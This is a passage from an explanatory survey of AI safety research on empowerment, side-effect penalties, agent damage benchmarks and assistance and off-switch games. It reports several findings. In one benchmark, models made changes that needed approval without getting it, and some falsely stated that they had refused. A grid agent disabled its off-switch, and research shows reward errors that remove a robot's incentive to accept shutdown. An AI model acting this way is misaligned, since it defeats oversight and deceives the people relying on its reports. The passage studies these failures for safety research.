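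Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Weighting both people equally is only one option, and the definition doesn't specify how much a bystander should count.

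### Disempowerment in real conversations

People who let a chatbot run part of their lives can be found in real conversations, without a grid. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. The risk of false beliefs was the most common, and its severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

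Some users asked for complete messages to a romantic partner, apparently sent them word for word and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, so user ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

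Sharma and colleagues define a different property from Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment, and say that theirs "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone who sends a scripted message could still have sent any other, so their empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense is intact. Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

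A lie can also make the two quantities differ. Suppose the robot leaves the doorway open but tells the person that it's blocked. The person can still reach all four rooms, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. If they had been using all four equally and now keep to two, their effective empowerment falls to 1 bit. Effective empowerment therefore reflects a deception that doesn't affect empowerment, though only empowerment falls when the person loses access to rooms they weren't using. Neither quantity would change if a false belief left the person's movements as varied as before.

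### Why a powerful agent need not be an aligned one

The same formula gives quite different information depending on whose actions go into it. If the actions are the robot's own, a robot that always carries the crate to the corner has an effective empowerment of zero, because its action is never in doubt. A robot that always blocks the doorway also has zero, and one that tosses a coin has 1 bit. All three have 1 bit of empowerment in the original sense, because each could have chosen either the doorway or the corner. Neither measure distinguishes the considerate robot, which uses the corner, from the inconsiderate one, which blocks the doorway.

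This is expected, because the agent's score doesn't depend on what anyone else wants or can do. A high score means that the agent's actions reliably affect whichever outcomes the experimenters recorded. This is a kind of capability, and Song and colleagues present it as one. The score may still be useful for safety, because it could help people find and examine the moments in a long transcript when an agent gained access to something.

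The person's score is closer to the original concern, but it requires a record of what the person does and what follows. Code editors and simulated kitchens keep such a record. A chat transcript contains the person's messages but little about the rest of their life, so it usually omits the outcomes that matter most.

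## Can side effects be measured without a list of everything that matters?

People who set a goal for an AI system can't list everything it should leave alone. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room probably won't add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Researchers designed impact measures to make such a list unnecessary. These measures penalize an action for how much it changes the world, or what the agent could still achieve in it, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the early proposals and called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

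Each formula for measuring side effects requires someone to choose a baseline, a set of outcomes that count, and a scale for weighing impact against the task. These choices involve many of the same judgments about what matters that a full list would.

### Four formulas

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking about a very powerful AI with a simple goal. If its goal were to filter spam, it might shut down the internet, and nobody could finish writing the clauses that rule out every plan of this kind. They proposed a general penalty instead:

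*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* rewards the task, *R* is the impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. To define *R*, they compare the world in which the AI comes on (*X*) with the world in which a chance fault keeps it off (¬*X*):

*R* = the maximum over *V* of |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|

*V* describes the world with a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. They hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables, and thought this might take billions of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. An outsider who wanted to know *R* would have to trust the AI's forecast or make a separate one.

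Researchers who train agents by reward had a simpler idea, which was to penalise an agent when it can no longer return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, objected that the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task itself is irreversible, like making an omelette, the agent has nothing left to lose by causing further damage. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

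Impact = the average over all states *s* of max(Reach(*s*′, *s*) − Reach(*s*ₜ, *s*), 0)

*s*ₜ is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline state. Reach(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and in between if getting there is slow or uncertain. Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on which options disappear. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy one object, replace it with another, and have as much empowerment as before.

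Computing this average exactly means comparing every pair of states, and it treats all states as equally important. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that the agent is not pursuing but could have had:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum over *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|

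Scale(*s*) = the sum over *i* of *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − *λ* × Penalty / Scale

*Qᵢ* is the Q-value for auxiliary reward *i*, the most the agent could still earn if that were its goal. The reasoning is that an action that ruins many arbitrary goals would probably also ruin the goal people should have specified. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down could improve its prospects on nearly every goal by hiding.

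The last of the four formulas came with a theoretical justification. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume that somebody will give the agent another task, as yet unknown, in the same environment. In a world without chance events, the agent gets a bonus proportional to

the average over possible tasks *i* of *γ*^max(*Nᵢ*, *N*′*ᵢ*)

where *Nᵢ* is the number of steps that task *i* would take from the current state and *N*′*ᵢ* is the number it would take from the baseline state. Because the formula uses the larger number, the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been anyway. Without this feature, it would have a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since some future task might involve the food.

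Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour interference. An auxiliary reward gives an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could earn more of it by departing from the baseline policy. Taking the baseline policy as given, they prove that their bonus never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment. In such an environment the bonus also produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so the paper mainly added a reason for using that measure.

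### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in 2018 on a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a diner eats any dish that reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Once the diner has eaten, the starting state can't be restored. An agent trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though doing so didn't help with its own task.

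The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem but can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as impact at every later step. The agent lifted the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

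The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with skipping only that action. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once and has no reason to reverse it. The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting under each baseline. The third grid contains a box. The agent can push it into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside.

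| Baseline | Leaves the diner's sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stepwise baseline also has a problem. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against opening the door, which the agent can't avoid. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so closing the door earns no credit. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, the one that led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

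Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both reverse an effect of the agent's own earlier action. People approve of closing the door because opening it was only a means to an end, but they object to returning the vase because rescuing it was the point of the task. A baseline contains no information about whether an effect was a means or the goal.

All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. If that crash is the baseline, spilling coffee on the seats counts as having no impact.

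Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, using random auxiliary rewards. The full version had the stepwise baseline, counted gains as well as losses, and used a perfect model of the grid to look ahead. It avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five grids, while every variant that lacked one of these features failed at least one test. For example, the version without a model disabled its off-switch. In the grid with a crate, as few as five random rewards stopped the agent from wedging the crate in a corner. These tests are good at exposing bad designs because everyone agrees on the right behaviour in each grid, but they can't show that a design will work where nobody has worked out the right behaviour in advance.

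### The crate in numbers

In the four-room example, suppose each auxiliary reward is 1 if the robot ever reaches a particular room, with no discounting. If the robot does nothing, it can reach all four rooms, so the Q-values are 1, 1, 1 and 1. If it sets the crate down in the doorway, they become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The penalty is 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the scale of 4. Carrying the crate to the corner leaves every Q-value at 1, so the penalty is 0.

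If the analyst includes rewards only for the near rooms, 1 and 2, blocking the doorway also has a penalty of 0. A longer list can also cause problems. The third row below has one reward for each of the 12 combinations of the robot's room and the crate's place (in hand, in the corner or in the doorway). Nobody can move the crate once it is down, so putting it in either the corner or the doorway rules out most of the combinations.

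| Outcomes that count | Scaled penalty, crate in doorway | Scaled penalty, crate in corner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in each of the four rooms | 0.50 | 0 |
| Robot in room 1 or room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every combination of robot's room and crate's place | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Suppose also that the robot earns 1 for putting the crate down and loses 0.1 for each step. Before any penalty, the doorway is worth 0.9 and the corner 0.7. With the four-room list, the robot chooses the corner whenever *λ* is above 0.4. With the 12 combinations, it never chooses the corner. It blocks the doorway when *λ* is below 1.08 and does nothing when *λ* is higher. Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2017 that if a designer starts with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weakens it little by little, the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

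These figures all measure the robot's access to the rooms. The person loses the same two rooms only because the person and the robot are on the same side of the doorway. If the robot could climb over the crate, the penalty in the top row would be 0, but the person would still lose both rooms.

### SafeLife

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as worlds grow. In puzzles with boxes and coins, Krakovna and colleagues computed the future-task bonus exactly for two boxes, and the agent caused no side effects. With three boxes, the program ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network's estimate of the bonus caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

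*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward. The grid also contains green patterns that are unrelated to the agent's task and easily disturbed. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with a single auxiliary reward that nobody designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. On most of the tasks, the agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The comparison agent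 used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

To score side effects, Turner and colleagues compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The score is the total distance that cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the comparison agent's | Task reward, relative to the comparison agent's |
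|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its initial state, did better on side effects in some of the static tasks but earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, that agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

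One arbitrary reward worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces what an agent could achieve under most goals, so almost any goal will register the damage. But this depends on the reward. In the crate example, a single reward for reaching room 3 would register the blocked doorway, but one for reaching room 1 would not. The SafeLife reward was computed from the agent's whole view, which probably made it sensitive to many kinds of change. This doesn't explain why using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain that either, though they found that more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. The agents were also mostly tested on the grids they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training grids.

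The SafeLife results are evidence that the AUP penalty is useful in training, but weaker evidence that it measures impact, because the side-effect score comes from a different formula that specifies what to protect. Turner and colleagues could tell that AUP was working only because they had decided in advance that green cells mattered.

### Files, websites and accounts

An AUP penalty for a language-model agent would require knowing how well the agent could do at each auxiliary goal after every possible action. Nobody can compute this for an agent with a command line and an email account. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that impact measures have been limited to simple worlds because the states of complex ones are hard to define or observe, and instead proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism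 for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but allow any scores in place of its Q-values, such as ratings from smaller models, so what the penalty measures depends on the scores used.

"Do nothing" is also hard to define for such an agent. If the agent takes a website offline to install an update and then does nothing, the site stays offline. The stepwise baseline therefore gives it no credit for bringing the site back, just as it gave no credit for closing the door. If the agent's job is to answer urgent emails, doing nothing may be its most harmful choice.

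But researchers can copy a computer system and compare its contents before and after the agent's work. This avoids the sushi problem if nothing else changes the copy, because the starting state is then also what inaction would have produced. The problem remains in a live system, where colleagues edit the same records while the agent works and a simple comparison would count their edits as the agent's.

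Several benchmarks from 2026 make this comparison, and all of them need a rule for which differences count. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes comparing business databases table by table while leaving out fields with no business meaning. Some filter like this is unavoidable because timestamps differ between runs even when nothing important does.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) specifies what counts as damage in each of 20 customer-service and IT tasks. A program checked for that damage by comparing the full database before and after each run, without using a language model for scoring. Nine models made 2,128 runs. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board to approve a change. At least one model from each of the six families made the change without approval in some runs. One family's models made the change while stating that they had refused, so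 anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

The damage was also irregular, in that no model caused it in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test run would miss the change 84% of the time. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even a perfect impact measure would have this sampling problem.

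The approval task also shows why comparing databases isn't enough. Anyone can change the altered field back, but the original change was still made without approval. The same change would have been fine a day later, after the board had met. Khurdi's specification includes the need for approval, which a general measure of how much the database changed would leave out.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) uses planted records, called canaries, as a sample of what an agent might destroy. The main score counts a run as damaging only if canaries the task gave no reason to touch are still missing or altered after an attempt at recovery. The comparison also covers permissions and settings. Before the experiment, the researchers damaged each database on purpose to check that their program would detect the damage. Most safety scores lack this kind of check against a known answer.

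Another approach is to list what the agent may change and count everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets:

Collateral damage = changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

The minus sign removes the authorised changes from the set of all changes. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorised change. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the Q3 plan" when two emails fit the description. The instructions told the models to ask when a request was unclear, and any change made before asking counted as damage. On tasks with clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed about the same share of all tasks (88%), but their rates of collateral damage were 7.5% and 23.9%.

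This comes closest to doing without a list of everything that matters, since it can count damage that nobody anticipated. It works because a narrow office task has a short list of permitted changes, unlike a request such as "sort out my finances". The score also doesn't measure severity, so a run that adds one unnecessary comment to a ticket counts the same as one that cancels a whole series of meetings. The researchers say it measures failure to stay within the user's authorisation, not actual harm.

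Some changes look harmless unless one knows the rest of the system's state. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) contains purpose-written examples of such changes and uses a language model to reconstruct the state and judge the risk. The researchers checked the model's verdicts against those of people and other models, but can't rule out errors that language models share.

### HarvestBench and the price of a harm

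Unlike these scores, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent would give up to avoid causing damage, though only for one named harm. In the game, a language model drives two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal is in the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses between driving over it without penalty and going around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel. The instructions don't mention animals, but one version says that the drivers' "morality" counts towards the score, without defining it.

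Rocks and hay bales serve as controls. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models evidently accounted for fuel penalties. Driving over a hay bale has no penalty, which helps to separate concern for animals from a general reluctance to hit things. The table gives results for five of the nine models, each over 30 games per version.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned | Hay bales driven over, morality mentioned |
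|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have nearly the same score for animals, but Sol avoided almost everything while Terra mostly avoided animals. The hay bales were needed to tell these patterns apart.

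The scores also depend heavily on the instructions. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. When Brazilek and colleagues told the same model that its treatment of animals would count, the rate fell below 1%. A single figure for how a model treats animals would therefore be misleading.

The model has to give up fuel to avoid the harm. Khurdi also put a dollar value on damage in five of the 20 tasks, but that value measures the damage an agent did, not what it would give up to prevent it. As the fuel needed to go around an animal rose from 1 to 8 units, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17% to 38.7%. In AUP, the designer chooses *λ*, the rate at which the agent should trade task reward against impact. By varying the fuel needed to avoid the harm, experimenters can estimate the rate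 at which a model actually makes that trade, though only for this harm and within this range of fuel use.

The models could also cause a second side effect in the game by taking corn from a neighbour's field, and all of them did. Mentioning morality cut animal deaths by more than 80 percentage points in five of the six reasoning models, but it made no significant difference to how much corn they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest this is because the game stopped and presented a choice whenever an animal was in the way, but never did so for the theft.

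## What must an assistance game know about the person being helped?

An assistant that knew what the person wanted wouldn't need a penalty for side effects, because it would already know whether they minded a blocked doorway. In an assistance game, the assistant has to learn what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game for a person and a robot who share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot's job is to increase the person's reward, not to copy their desires. If someone heads for the coffee machine every morning, the robot should learn to make them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

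The mathematical definition of an assistance game determines what a good assistant would do, including when it should ask before acting. The answer depends on facts about the person, such as what they might want, how often they make mistakes and what they know. Researchers make these facts up in artificial games, but nobody has them for the users of a deployed assistant.

### The terms of the game

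The game starts with a goal, *θ*, drawn at random from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible goal. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees the goal. At every step, both players see the state of the world, *s*. The person chooses action *a*ₕ and the robot chooses *a*ᵣ, and both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*). The best pair of policies has the highest *J*, the total discounted reward averaged over possible goals and chance events.

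This definition assumes that somebody can program both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Researchers therefore usually fix a human model, an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what they do. They then compute the assistant's best response, the policy that earns the most alongside a person who follows that rule. The assistant only has to keep track of the current state and its belief about the goal, which it updates after each of the person's actions:

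new belief in *θ* ∝ old belief in *θ* × *P*(action | state, *θ*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the human model, and if it is wrong, the assistant will draw false conclusions from accurate observations.

| Term | In the four rooms | For a deployed language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Positions and moves | Messages, commands and files, which logs contain |
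| Possible goals | The person needs rooms 3 and 4, or doesn't | No list exists |
| Prior | Even odds | Unknown |
| Shared reward | A number for each goal and outcome | Unknown, with ratings or a judge model as proxies |
| Person's policy | A chosen error rate | Logs contain what people typed, but not the goal behind it |
| Assistant's policy | Computed from the other terms | The model itself, which anyone with access can sample |

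To measure how well a real assistant plays, we would compare its *J* with the *J* of the best response. Computing either value requires every term that the right-hand column lists as missing or unknown.

### When is it best to ask?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once and bypass the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The gain from waiting is

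Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. The last term is what the robot would get from the better of its other two choices.

A person who never errs allows an action only if it would do them no harm. If such a person switches a robot off, the robot has avoided a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for this person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

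In the four rooms, suppose that blocking the doorway is worth +1 if the person doesn't need rooms 3 and 4 and −3 if they do, and that the robot considers these equally likely. Its choices are then worth:

- Blocking the doorway without asking: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1
- Doing nothing: 0
- Asking a person who never errs: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Asking a person who decides wrongly 30% of the time: 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × (−3) = −0.1

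At an error rate of *ε*, asking is worth 0.5 − 2*ε*, so it stops being worthwhile when the error rate reaches 25%. Whether the robot should ask therefore depends on how often people make errors, which the game takes as given.

If a robot doesn't ask and gives even odds that the person will mind, it does nothing, which is harmless. The same calculation with other priors shows that the robot is more dangerous when it is fairly confident that the person won't mind.

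| Chance that the person needs rooms 3 and 4 | Best choice without asking | Asking is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Block the doorway | 2.9% |
| 10% | Block the doorway | 25% |
| 25% | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Do nothing | 25% |
| 80% | Do nothing | 7.7% |

If the chance is 10% and the person errs 30% of the time, the robot's best choice is to block the doorway without asking. A robot that is certain about *U* should defer only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

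Certainty can also come from a designer's mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the four-room example, if the designer left needing rooms 3 and 4 off the list of possible goals, the robot would give that goal a probability of zero, and no protest from the person could raise it. Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

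The overall error rate isn't enough to settle the matter either, because some errors cost more than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake:

*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. At even odds in the four rooms, such a person could be wrong almost 30% of the time on average before asking stopped being worthwhile. If the person's only mistake is to approve the block when they do need the far rooms, the limit is about 17%.

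We couldn't work out a person's error rate from a log of their decisions. Suppose the person wants to allow the block half the time. Someone who never errs would then allow it half the time, and so would someone who errs 30% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. To count errors, we need to know what the person wanted on each occasion, which is what the assistant was supposed to find out.

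### What the person can see

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even a perfectly rational person should sometimes not be asked. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files and can either run it or ask first. The code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, which only the assistant can see. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, which the assistant can't see. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

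| Person's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant's best policy is then to always ask. The person agrees when the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the person can see the full number, the assistant does best by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B, which raises the average payoff to 1.33. This is because the person, who can't see the type of code, now has reason to agree on version 1.1, where type B would help more than type A would hurt. Their answers therefore get better for type B and worse for type A. If the assistant asked every time, the average would be only 1.17.

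Giving the person more information has therefore halved how often the assistant should ask. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant's optimal rate of asking can also fall when it has less information or can send the person more messages. But always asking is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows.

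The share of decisions on which an assistant defers is easy to measure, but in this example a fall from 100% to 50% leaves the person better off. To distinguish this from a harmful fall, an evaluator would need to know what each party could see. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking does not lower the payoff, that the game lasts one step, and that both players know its rules.

### What the person's actions mean

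People who know that a robot is learning from them have reason to act differently from people working alone. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that the person strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave this way.

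In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study what happens when the robot expects such signals. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, with two blocks already in place. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one.

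A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone learns little when the person places a block at the side, because that move is the only correct one for the wide shape but also one of two correct moves for the tall shape. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability *b*, the move raises that probability to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot finishes the tall shape whatever the person does.

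A robot that expects the person to signal their goal takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, which works just as well and is clearer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any "action-separable" game. In such a game, the reasoning leads to a different signal for each goal, and the person gives up nothing by sending it. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player, which is far less than solving a general assistance game takes. The proof applies in the limit of perfect rationality, and the two-shape task is their only test. The paperclip example fails the second condition, because the person gives up 0.02 to send the signal.

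Whether expecting signals helps depends on whether the person knows the convention. Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and that a person who wants the tall shape chooses between the two correct moves by coin toss. The robot that expects signals will build the wrong shape 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). The robot that doesn't expect them will be wrong only 20% of the time, when the person wants the wide shape. In reply to this kind of objection, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that expecting signals gives people more control over the robot even if the human model is inaccurate. That seems right, but people benefit from this control only if they know which signals they are sending.

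People and assistants could instead develop a convention by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this case. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, and it assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a deployed assistant might get only a thumbs-up.

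### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The goal is a plan that only the person sees. It assigns one of ten block types, including air, to each cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

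Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the learning algorithm from the SafeLife experiments. It could easily build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. The reward was very noisy because it depended partly on the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about the plan could be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from building.

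Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, but in this game both depend on the hidden plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore added two outputs ("heads") to the neural network. One predicts which type of block belongs in each cell, and the other predicts the person's next action. The network learns to make both predictions from simulated games in which the training program has access to the plan.

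The table shows averages over games with a simulated person, using houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

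AssistanceZero did just as well without the search once training was over, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a model to simulate the person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half the sessions, and compared eight human models. The table shows three of these models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of real people building alone, and lower is better.

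| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model that only imitated people was best at predicting single actions, but its small errors seem to have accumulated, and it built about half as fast as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues instead chose the model that also plans ahead, partly because assistants trained with such models tended to work well with the other simulated people.

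It is hard to say in general how much such differences matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in a human model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

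Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tested their assistant with real players. Each player built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, an expert human assistant 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break others like them. The imitating assistant had only about nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, so its low rating is weak evidence of how well imitation would work with more data.

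This is good evidence that an assistant can plan under uncertainty about a huge number of goals. It doesn't show where the goals and rewards would come from outside the game. In the game, a goal was a grid of blocks, so a program could count the correct ones, and the prior was a dataset of houses that the program could sample. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter to their sister has no such grid, and nobody has a dataset of what people in that position want.

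### Language models in every role

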